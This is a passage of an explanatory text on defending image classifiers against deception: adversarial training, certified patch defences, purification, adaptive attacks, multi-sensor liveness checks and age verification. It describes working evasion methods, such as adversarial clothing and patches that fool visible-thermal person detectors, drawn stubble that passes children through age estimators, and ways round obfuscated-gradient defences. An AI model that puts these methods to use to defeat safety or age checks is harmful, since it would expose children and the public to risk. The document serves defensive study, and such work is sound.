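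The three-feature model has the same weakness. After its update, it withstands a change of 0.2 to every feature. But an attacker who can change only the first feature, by any amount, can lower it from 0.5 to 0. The score then falls from 0.955 to −0.12, and the model misses the person.

Wu and colleagues next trained the model on rectangles. For each photo, their software moved a grey rectangle covering about 10 per cent of the picture to find where it raised the loss most, then computed a pattern inside it. These models resisted the glasses far better, even though glasses aren't rectangular, and also resisted patches that covered 20 per cent of a face photo. In a similar test with stickers on stop signs, a model trained on rectangles was right more than 90 per cent of the time under strong attacks, compared with under 50 per cent for the best standard version.

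Training on a similar kind of change can therefore be enough, even without examples of the exact attack. Rectangles, glasses and stickers all make a large change to a small part of the picture. However, Wu and colleagues added the glasses and stickers digitally, and tested classifiers that judge identity and road signs, not a person's state. Real glasses would have to work after printing and from different angles, so they might be easier to resist than digital ones.

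More recent work finds the same limit outside vision. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) trained malware detectors on one of two attacks and tested them on the other. Training on small computed changes did not reliably help against the second attack, MalGuise, and training on MalGuise gave no protection against small computed changes. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also lists poor transfer between threat models among the main weaknesses of training on attacks. *Learning to Verify* (2026) says only that protection may weaken when the attack differs from the one used in training.

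That caution seems right, because some protection carries over to other kinds of attack. Wang and colleagues trained their largest model only on attacks that limit the change to each pixel, then tested it on attacks that limit the total change to the picture, measured in two ways. It beat earlier models with the same kind of training by about 14 points on one measure and 13 on the other. But all of these attacks compute changes to pixels, so they are much more like each other than like a false beard.

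### When two protections conflict

Developers could train on every kind of attack they can think of, but protection against one can weaken protection against another. Suppose a model judges a state from one strong cue and ten weak ones. The strong cue is worth +1 when the state is present and −1 when it is absent, and each weak cue is worth +0.1 or −0.1 in the same way. The model gives the strong cue a positive weight a and each weak cue a positive weight b. When the state is present, the model is right if its score is above zero, and without an attack that score is a + b.

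One attacker can shift every cue by 0.2. This lowers the strong cue to 0.8 and each weak cue to −0.1, so the score becomes 0.8a − b. The model is still right only if b is less than 0.8a, which means relying mainly on the strong cue. Another attacker can replace the strong cue with −1 but can't change the weak ones. The score is then −a + b, and the model is right only if b is greater than a, which means relying mainly on the weak cues. No choice of weights meets both conditions, so the model can't withstand both attacks.

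A neural network is more flexible than this example, but similar conflicts can arise. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied such trade-offs theoretically and experimentally in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), which tests another way of training on several attack types, points out that Tramèr and Boneh did not mention restarting their attacks from different random points. Their models might therefore be less robust than reported.

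### Why training cannot remove a good pose

Adversarial training assumes that the correct label stays the same when the picture changes. A child with a drawn moustache is still a child, so developers can add her photo to the training data and label it correctly. Posing creates a different problem. When a man who isn't in pain grimaces convincingly, his picture may match that of a patient who is in pain, but the two pictures need opposite labels.

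Suppose a model cannot distinguish between 100 recordings, 70 of people in pain and 30 of people pretending. Training it on all of them with correct labels would lead it to assign such a recording a 70 per cent probability of showing real pain. More examples would only make that estimate more precise, and the total variation limit described for pain detectors would still apply.

Making S larger doesn't help. If S included changes large enough to turn a relaxed face into a grimace, some of the altered faces would look exactly like those of real patients. Training would then require the model to label the same face "no pain" when it came from the first man and "pain" when it came from a patient.

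Training on posed examples still helps when they differ from genuine ones in a way the system records, as they did in timing for the San Diego pain detectors. But that was ordinary training on better data, without a search for the worst allowed change to the input.

### Guarantees against patches

A classifier that scores well under attack has been shown to resist only the attacks in the test. A *certified* defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed. One such method, *randomised smoothing*, adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the classifier's most common answer. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, its guarantee usually covers only changes too small for a person to notice. When Wu and colleagues tested randomised smoothing against the computed glasses, accuracy fell below 20 per cent even for fairly weak attacks.

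Defences against patches need a different proof, because a patch can change a small area completely. *PatchCleanser* (2021) introduced a defence that works with any image classifier and doesn't need to know where the patch is. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) calls PatchCleanser the best certified patch defence for pictures with one label, and extends it to pictures with several.

The software covers part of the picture with a blank mask, classifies what remains, and repeats this with the mask in many positions. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. If they disagree, it checks each minority answer by keeping the mask that produced it and adding a second mask in every position in turn. If all the two-mask answers match the minority answer, it returns the minority answer. If no minority answer passes, it returns the majority answer.

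The guarantee holds if at least one mask covers the whole patch and the model labels the unattacked picture correctly under every pair of masks. The mask that covers the patch then always produces the correct answer. If that answer is in the minority, it passes the second round because the first mask still covers the patch. A wrong minority answer fails because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the correct answer. The software therefore returns the correct label whatever is printed on the patch.

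To make sure that some mask covers the patch, the developer has to assume a maximum patch size. *PatchCURE* (2023) gives the rule. If the patch is at most p pixels wide and the masks are s pixels apart, each mask must be at least

p + s − 1

pixels wide. Take a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a patch 32 pixels wide and masks 33 pixels apart. The masks must be 64 pixels wide, and six positions across and six down make 36 masks. Checking the guarantee for one picture takes 36 classifications with one mask and 630 with two.

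The patch in this example covers 2 per cent of the picture. If it were twice as wide, each mask would have to be 96 pixels wide, and two masks could hide more than a third of the picture. The model would still have to give the correct answer from the rest. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) describes how developers prepare models for this by training them on pictures with pieces cut out.

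That paper defines *certified robust accuracy* as the share of test pictures for which the guarantee holds. No patch attack within the limits can push accuracy on the test set below that share. The check requires the correct label, so an operator can run it on test photos but not on a stranger's selfie, whose correct label is unknown.

The guarantee is attractive for judgements of state because it covers any content that fits within the assumed patch, which could include a drawn moustache as well as a computed pattern. The model would have to recognise a child as a child with any two parts of her face hidden, which may be possible because the rest of the face still holds cues to age. Drowsiness is harder because two masks could hide both eyes, leaving the software no eyelids to measure. A full beard or a patterned shirt may be too large for any practical mask, and the guarantee doesn't cover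 small changes spread over the whole picture.

### Cleaning the picture first

*Input purification* tries to remove the attack before the image reaches the classifier. Some methods blur or compress the image. Others add random noise and then use an image generator to reconstruct a clean version, which is meant to remove the attacker's pattern along with the noise. DiffClean applies the same idea to a visible disguise by removing make-up before an age check. Purification leaves the classifier unchanged, so developers can add it to a model they can't retrain.

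If g is the cleaning step and f the classifier, the system's answer is f(g(x)). An attacker who knows this can compute a change for the whole system:

maximise L(f(g(x + δ)), y) over all changes δ in S.

A pattern computed for f alone may disappear during cleaning, so the attacker uses this calculation to search for one that survives. Random noise makes the search harder, though the attacker can average over many random versions, as designers of clothing patterns average over camera angles. Stronger cleaning removes more patterns but also more of the real picture, including wrinkles and other fine details that indicate age. Cleaning also can't remove a posed grimace, because it involves no added pattern.

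### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Without one, a test may show only that an old attack fails against a new defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences that had recently appeared at leading machine learning conferences, and got round all of them. The defences' designers had tried to use adaptive attacks, but their tests were incomplete.

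Earlier reviews had similar results. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that researchers evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and then found that seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference relied on *obfuscated gradients*. Such a defence hides the slopes that an attacker uses to calculate how to change an image, but changes that fool the classifier still exist.

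For example, suppose the software rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 10. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the answer, so the calculated slope is zero and a standard attack can't use it to choose how to change the pixel. But the attacker can ignore the rounding when calculating the direction, then make the change large enough to survive it. Testing with only the standard attack would therefore make the defence look strong when it offers hardly any protection.

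A defence can sometimes be broken within hours. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes an attack on a method that plants deliberate weaknesses in a model and raises an alarm when someone exploits them. Going from first reading the code to the final break took two and a half hours, which the paper describes as fairly typical. The attacker needed nothing more sophisticated than a well-known method with a new loss function.

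Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. This raises a question about the benchmark scores, because AutoAttack is automatic. It is useful for comparing adversarially trained models with no unusual components, and researchers have tried it on many of them. But its score is only an upper limit on a model's accuracy against the worst allowed change, and the real accuracy could be much lower for a defence that its four attacks don't suit.

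Defences against disguises also need adaptive tests. A fair test of the retrained age classifiers would let people who knew about the retraining try other disguises and learn which ones worked.

### What DARPA's programme produced

DARPA, the US agency whose sensor the Marines evaded, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to develop a new generation of defences (DARPA, 2019). The agency criticised existing defences for protecting only against specific attacks that their developers had defined in advance.

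The public results are largely tools for research and testing. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* lists a testbed called Armory, a software library called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, training materials, and APRICOT, a collection of photos of printed adversarial patches in real scenes. Contributors included IBM, Google Research, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Two Six Technologies.

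Armory lets researchers test a defence against known attacks in repeatable scenarios and vary the conditions (DARPA, 2021). It uses a toolbox that other researchers began outside the GARD programme and GARD developed further. The toolbox also covers attacks that corrupt training data, copy a model or extract private information from it. These tools make it easier to repeat tests and compare defences, but researchers still have to design an adaptive attack for each new defence.

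GARD was due to wind down in the 2024 fiscal year. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that DARPA had passed some of the programme's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, told the publication that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and noise patterns. That is DARPA's own assessment, and even a state-of-the-art defence can fail against an attack that its developers left out.

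## Checks that combine several cues

Training on attacks protects a classifier mainly against the deceptions its developers expected. Many services therefore add a *multi-cue check*, which passes someone only if several signs, sensors or sources agree. An age check, for example, may require an adult face, a live person and a picture from a real camera. Someone who can fake one of these may still fail the others, unless a single fake satisfies all three.

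### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose that three checks each accept 20 per cent of fakes and wrongly reject 3 per cent of genuine people. If their errors are independent, a rule that requires all three accepts

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent

of fakes. Genuine people fail if any one check rejects them, so the rule rejects

1 − 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 8.7 per cent

of them. Looser rules shift the errors the other way.

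| Rule | Fakes accepted | Genuine people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 20% | 3% |
| All three must pass | 0.8% | 8.7% |
| At least two must pass | 10.4% | 0.3% |
| Any one is enough | 48.8% | 0.003% |

An operator could also make a single check strict enough to reject 8.7 per cent of genuine people, so a comparison between one check and three is fair only if both reject genuine people at the same rate.

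Independence is a strong assumption. If the same fakes pass all three checks, combining the checks still accepts 20 per cent of fakes. Even a partial overlap removes much of the benefit. Suppose one fake in ten passes every check, and the rest pass each check independently 11.1 per cent of the time. Each check still accepts 20 per cent of fakes overall, but all three together accept 10.1 per cent, more than twelve times the 0.8 per cent expected if errors were independent.

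Separate tests of the three checks would show 20 per cent in all these cases, so testers have to put the same fakes through every check and count how many pass all three. Overlap is good for genuine people, because if bad lighting causes every wrong rejection, the three checks reject the same 3 per cent of people and combining them rejects no one else.

When people want to hide a state, such as drowsiness at the wheel, a check is stricter if any one cue can trigger the alarm than if all the cues must agree. If an eye camera and a steering sensor each miss 20 per cent of drowsy drivers independently, an alarm that either can trigger misses 4 per cent, while an alarm that needs both misses 36 per cent. However, the stricter rule also exposes the driver to false alarms from both sensors.

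### What it costs to fake a cue

Attackers choose what to fake by weighing the effort or money it takes against what they gain. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game in which a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" then responds to it. In the paper's example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do well. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy books and leave them unread in the attic.

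A person with true features x can present different features y at a cost c(x, y), and picks the y that makes

f(y) − c(x, y)

as large as possible. People therefore change their features only if the cheapest change that gets them accepted costs less than acceptance is worth to them. The Jury, for its part, wants its answers to match people's original features.

Suppose passing an age check is worth 10 units of effort to a teenager, and faking its three cues takes 3, 4 and 6 units. If one cue were enough to pass, she would gain by faking any of them. Faking all three takes 13 units, so a check that requires them all deters her. She would still gain by cheating a check that accepts any two, because the easiest pair takes 7. And if a single forgery that takes 8 units supplies all three cues, she gains 2 even when all three are required.

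Sharing a program lowers the price further. If a thousand people split the cost of a program that costs 5,000 to write, each pays 5. They may pay nothing if its creator gives it away, as the maker of the tool aimed at Discord's check did.

A cue is worth adding if it is easy to show for people who are in the state and hard for people who are not. Raising one's hands is as easy for a soldier faking surrender as for one who means it, and requiring a second easy gesture makes faking hardly any harder.

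Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find a nearly optimal rule when the cost of changing features from x to y has the form max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)). They prove that, for general cost functions, even a good approximation is computationally hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding a locally optimal rule is hard too. These hardness results concern the worst case and don't rule out good rules in practice. On spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' 2015 method beat a standard classifier even when only a little gaming occurred and the estimated costs were rough. A similar analysis of age checks or pain claims would need estimates of the cost of faking each cue, and nobody seems to have published any.

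### Checks in sequence

Many services run their checks one after another, which can make faking easier. For example, a boy could wear a false beard for the age estimate, then take it off so that his face matches an identity card. If both checks used the same picture, he would have to pass both at once.

*Sequential Strategic Screening* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two numerical features, a and b, which both start at zero. One test requires 4b − 3a to be at least 1, and the other requires a to be at least 1. The effort of a change is the straight-line distance moved. To pass both tests at once, a person has to move both features to 1, a distance of √2, or about 1.41. If she takes the tests in sequence, she can raise b to 0.25 to pass the first, then raise a to 1 to pass the second, for a total distance of 1.25. She would then fail the first test if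 she had to take it again, but it isn't repeated.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for linear tests like these, getting through a sequence never takes more effort than passing the same tests together, and sometimes takes far less. The order can matter. If the tests in this example were reversed, the least effort needed would again be 1.41. An organisation can tighten each test to allow for this, and they construct a sequence that lets no unqualified person through and still serves the organisation better than simultaneous tests would. Their model assumes that people know every test exactly, but a teenager facing an age check does not.

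### The burden on honest people

Rules that deter fakers also cost genuine people time, money and sometimes access. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this the *social burden*. For each person who deserves to pass, they take the lowest cost at which that person could pass, and then average these costs:

social burden = E[ min c(x, y) over all y that the rule accepts | the person deserves to pass ].

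An invented age check shows how unevenly the burden can fall. Of 100 adults, 95 pass a face scan with no effort and 5 need 2 units of effort to retake it, so the average burden is 0.1 units. The service then also demands an identity document. Fetching one takes 90 of the adults 1 unit of effort each, but the other 10 have none and would each need 20 units to get one. The document requirement adds 2.9 units to the average burden, and those 10 people account for more than two thirds of the increase. If using the service is worth 10 units of effort to them, they give up.

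Milli and colleagues prove that, under broad assumptions about costs, any rule that is more accurate against strategic people than the ordinary best rule always increases the burden on honest people. They also show that this burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the institution becomes more accurate. An institution can choose an intermediate threshold, giving up some accuracy to reduce the burden.

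The theorem compares rules that use the same features. A new sensor that better separates genuine people from fakers could reduce both kinds of error, and it may add almost no burden if it works without the user's help.

British children, at least, don't seem to find the checks hard. Biometric Update's *Basic visual manipulations can fool some FAE, but there’s a solution* reports that 89 per cent in the Internet Matters survey described facial age estimation as easy, and 88 per cent said the same of uploading a government document. But 46 per cent also thought age checks were easy to bypass. The high figures for ease of use may hide the difficulties of people who have no document to upload.

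### Colour, depth, infrared and heat

Liveness checks can add sensors that record different physical properties. A colour image captures fine texture but depends on the lighting. Infrared images change less with the lighting. A depth sensor measures shape, so it can expose a photo shown on a flat tablet. A thermal camera records skin temperature.

*Biometric Face Presentation Attack Detection with Multi-Channel Convolutional Neural Network* (2019) introduced a dataset, WMCA, that contains all four kinds of image, aligned in space and time. Its fakes include prints, replayed videos, mannequins, glasses, and paper, silicone, rigid and transparent masks. According to *Can Your Face Detector Do Anti-spoofing?* (2020), WMCA has 1,679 videos of only 72 people. The dataset in *A Comprehensive Evaluation on Multi-channel Biometric Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) adds several wavelengths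 of near and shortwave infrared.

The software then has to merge the results, and a simple way is to average them. If p is the score for a live face from each sensor, between 0 and 1, the rule is to accept when

(p_colour + p_infrared + p_depth) / 3 ≥ 0.5.

Suppose a fake scores 0.9 in colour, 0.8 in infrared and 0.05 in depth, because it is flat. The average is 0.58, so the system accepts the fake because the two high scores offset the correct low score for depth. A rule that required every sensor to reach 0.5 would have rejected the fake, but it would also reject a genuine user whenever one sensor had a bad reading.

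Hsu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing with Domain Adaptation*, weight each sensor by how steady its scores are. Their software repeats each prediction several times while randomly switching off some of the features, and gives less weight to a sensor whose score swings widely. With three sensors, the steadiest can receive up to 58 per cent of the total weight. If that is the depth sensor in the example, and the other two share the rest equally, the combined score falls to 0.39 and the fake fails. If the depth readings are noisy instead, and the other two sensors are equally steady, the combined score rises to 0.73.

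So the weighting helps when steadier sensors are also more accurate, and an attacker would look for a fake that fools one sensor steadily. A mistake could also have lasting effects, because Hsu and colleagues use the combined score to label new images, from which the model then learns. A fake labelled as live would teach the model to accept similar ones. The researchers try to limit this by making the model learn less from new images when its adaptation becomes unstable.

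Another approach is to test whether the sensors' readings fit together. Chong, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing via Cross-Modal Feature Transitions*, noticed that the differences between a person's colour, infrared and depth images are much alike from one live face to the next. Their software stores a typical live face for each sensor. It measures how far a new face lies from these (S_d) and how far the differences between its images depart from the typical differences (S_t). The suspicion score is

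0.5 × S_t + 0.5 × S_d.

When a check compares colour, infrared and depth images, a fake has to match real skin in each image and also reproduce the relations between them. Comparing two sensors helps less when they record similar things. Comparing colour with infrared helped least, because live and fake faces differed little on that comparison. Alone, it gave an average error of 19.8 per cent in one test, against 17.9 per cent for infrared with depth and 16.5 per cent for all three comparisons together.

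### When a sensor is missing

Those results come from a demanding test in which the software had to judge faces from a dataset it had not trained on, with infrared or depth images missing. Real systems face both problems. Chong and colleagues warn that a model that does well on its training datasets may fail on attacks missing from those datasets, and many phones and laptops have no depth sensor.

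In a harder test of the same kind, a basic model that filled the gaps with zeros had an average error of 35.1 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The full method reduced this to 22.6 per cent. If both kinds of error were equally frequent, it would still accept more than a fifth of the fakes and reject more than a fifth of the genuine users.

Part of the improvement came from a second network that uses the colour image to estimate what the missing sensors would have recorded. Adding it to the basic model lowered the error by 3 points, to 32.1 per cent. Such estimates can help the model make better use of the colour image, but they can't supply evidence that the image lacks. If a face on a screen produces the same colour image as a real face, the network will estimate the same depth for both.

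An attacker may also disable some of the sensors. If a system continues with colour alone whenever its infrared camera gives no picture, an attacker can avoid the infrared check by making that camera fail. The system could prevent this by refusing to continue, but it would also shut out honest users whose sensor is broken or missing.

### One pattern against two cameras

The most detailed measurements of attacks on several sensors at once come from tests of software that detects people with an ordinary and a thermal camera. The software detects only whether someone is present, so the results apply only by analogy to classifiers that judge expression, age or surrender.

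Pairing an ordinary camera with a thermal one can help against printed patterns, which hardly show in a thermal image, and against patches that change only the heat, which hardly show in an ordinary one. In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) got round this defence with patches whose shape both cameras record. They cut the patches from white aerogel, an insulating material that stands out from clothing in an ordinary image and hides body heat from the thermal camera.

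Their program searched for a shape that fooled both detectors. A shape's score for each camera rose as the detector's confidence fell, reaching 1 at the detection threshold. The program ranked shapes by the lower of their two scores. A shape that scores 1.5 for the ordinary camera and 0.8 for the thermal one has a higher total than a shape that scores 1.1 for both, but the thermal camera would still detect the person. Ranking by the lower score raised the success rate from 51 to 73 per cent.

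That figure is the share of 120 test images in which both the ordinary and thermal versions of the detector YOLOv3 missed the person. With another detector, Faster R-CNN, the share was 69 per cent. Simple shapes such as circles and squares, of the same size and in the same place, succeeded only 5 per cent of the time, so covering part of the body does not explain the result.

With real patches on a person standing 4 metres away, the attack succeeded in 73.5 per cent of frames from the front, 57 per cent outdoors and 46.5 per cent from 30 degrees to the side. Adversarial training cut the success rate in the digital test from 73 to 50 per cent. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) instead computed a separate pattern for each camera and fixed a cold patch to the back of a printed poster.

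*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* extended the idea to a shirt and trousers. A program divided the clothing into squares 25 millimetres wide and assigned each one either a printed colour or a thin aluminium film, which changes the thermal image. Five volunteers appeared in 116 videos, filmed from all sides at 2 to 15 metres. The researchers tested detectors that merge the two cameras' images at the start, features halfway through, or predictions at the end, as well as separate detectors for each camera. The table gives the share of people missed.

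| Worn or carried | Merged images | Merged features | Merged predictions | Ordinary camera only | Thermal camera only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 15.2% | 19.6% | 15.3% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Random pattern | 15.6% | 21.5% | 15.3% | 8.8% | 9.7% |
| Patch of Wei and colleagues | 33.4% | 33.3% | 27.6% | 21.0% | 22.2% |
| Computed clothing | 73.5% | 76.5% | 79.2% | 61.2% | 64.4% |

The 2023 patch did much worse here than in its designers' own test, probably because it is small and this test included views from the side and back. The random pattern had almost no effect, so the clothing's success came from its computed design.

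The detectors that used both cameras missed the wearer more often than either single-camera detector, so a second sensor doesn't guarantee a safer system. Merging may not be the cause, because the merged detectors were different models and also missed more people in ordinary clothes.

A guard could instead run the two single-camera detectors side by side and respond if either finds someone. How often both would miss the wearer depends on how much their misses overlap, which can't be worked out from the two rates alone. Both would miss the wearer 39 per cent of the time if their misses were independent, 61 per cent if the misses overlapped as much as the rates allow, and 26 per cent if they overlapped as little as possible. All three figures are far above the roughly 1 per cent that independent misses would give for ordinary clothes.

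Keeping a detector's design secret offers some protection against an attack computed for a single design. In simulation, a pattern computed for the merged-image detector almost never fooled the separate detectors. But a pattern computed against all four designs succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time against each of them, and between 76 and 99 per cent of the time against other detectors not used to compute it. The researchers also tried eight defences, including adversarial training, and report that the attack still succeeded at least 70 per cent of the time.

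### Cues that arrive together

Adding a pulse, a voice or a prompted movement to a face check provides independent evidence against a photo, which has none of them, but not against a live face swap. The person behind the swap supplies the pulse and the movement, and a voice changer could add the right voice.

Testing whether the cues match each other is more promising. Software could compare lip movements with the sound of a randomly chosen phrase, or compare the timing of the pulse in different parts of the face. Two fakes made separately may each be convincing but still not match. But a program that generates the face and voice together would avoid that mismatch.

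Whether a further check helps therefore depends on the deception, as these examples show.

| Deception | A check that could expose it | A check it would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Photo on a tablet | Depth sensor | A second age estimator |
| Drawn moustache | Identity document | Depth sensor or pulse |
| Injected live face swap | Signature from the camera's hardware | Pulse or prompted movement |
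| Rehearsed grimace | Medical examination | Liveness check |
| Feigned surrender | What the person does next | A second camera |

Evidence from outside the picture is often the most valuable addition, provided the attacker doesn't control it too. In the case of the false medical convoy, the signals all agreed because one enemy had arranged them. An authenticated emblem would make one of those signals much harder to forge.

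### Fallback routes

Layered age checks often do not require every layer to agree. A platform estimates a user's age from a selfie, and anyone who looks too young can show a document instead. The user passes if either route succeeds. If a child gets through the face scan with probability a, and otherwise gets through the fallback with probability b, the total is

a + (1 − a) × b.

The best algorithm in NIST's August 2025 results accepted 1.9 per cent of 17-year-olds at a challenge age of 25. Suppose that 10 per cent of those it stopped could pass the document check with an older sibling's card. The platform would then admit 11.7 per cent of all 17-year-olds. A perfect face scan would lower this only to 10 per cent, so the money would be better spent on improving the document check.

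Young-looking adults need the fallback, even though removing it would be simpler. A better fallback adds information, for instance by comparing the face on the document with a fresh selfie. That stops most attempts to use a stranger's card, though perhaps not a lookalike sibling's.

The Internet Matters survey suggests that children already prefer easier methods, such as entering a false birthday or borrowing a login, to fooling a face scan. An attacker can also skip the check by taking over an account that an adult has verified.

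### Reviewers who see the same fake

A human reviewer adds protection only if the reviewer and the software make different mistakes. They probably do with a drawn moustache, since many people would notice it on a child's face. But the San Diego observers did little better than chance at detecting faked pain.

Suppose the San Diego software flags 85 of 100 fakers and 15 of 100 genuine patients, and a flag counts only if a reviewer who watches the same video confirms it. If the reviewer is no better than a coin toss, he confirms about 43 of the fakers and 8 of the patients. As if the insurer had ignored every second flag, this halves the false accusations but also clears half of the detected fakers, and the proportion of fakers among the accused stays the same.

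A reviewer who looks only at flagged cases can correct false alarms but never sees the fakes that the software accepted. In principle, exam software worked this way, but schools left most of the flagged recordings unreviewed. Reviewers are more useful if they also check a random sample of accepted cases and have information the software lacks, such as the person's medical history or answers from a phone call.

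### Does a disguise survive the whole age check?

Experiments with false beards and make-up tested only the age estimator. Sarridis and colleagues acknowledge this and note that platforms can combine the visual estimate with other signals, such as network and account activity. They call it "an open question" whether a disguise that fools the estimator would also get a child past such a system.

Biometric Update points out the same limit and describes age assurance as increasingly layered. The solution in its headline, however, is a small classifier trained on features from the existing visual models, which stay unchanged. The Greek study did not test a layered system, so it can't show how much the other layers help.

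In one photo collection, the age estimator MiVOLO let through 69 of 100 children aged 6 to 12 with drawn-on stubble, and 20 of 100 without it. Suppose a second check, based on account activity, later caught 60 per cent of the children who got in, whether or not they were disguised. About 28 disguised children would remain, compared with 8 undisguised ones. The second check would reduce both numbers, but disguised children would still be about three and a half times as likely to succeed.

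The true effect could be smaller, because children who plan a disguise may also know to enter an adult's birth date and follow adult accounts, which would make the other signals less useful against them. It could be larger if a platform treats disagreement between signals as a warning and asks for a document when, for example, a face that looks 25 belongs to an account whose friends are all 12. Activity signals also take time to accumulate, so a child may use the service for days or weeks before they reveal her age.

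Researchers could settle much of this with a trial that sends the same volunteers through a complete system with and without a disguise. They would record the result of every layer, allow retries and fallback routes, and check some weeks later which accounts were still open. They would also have to include adults to count wrong rejections.
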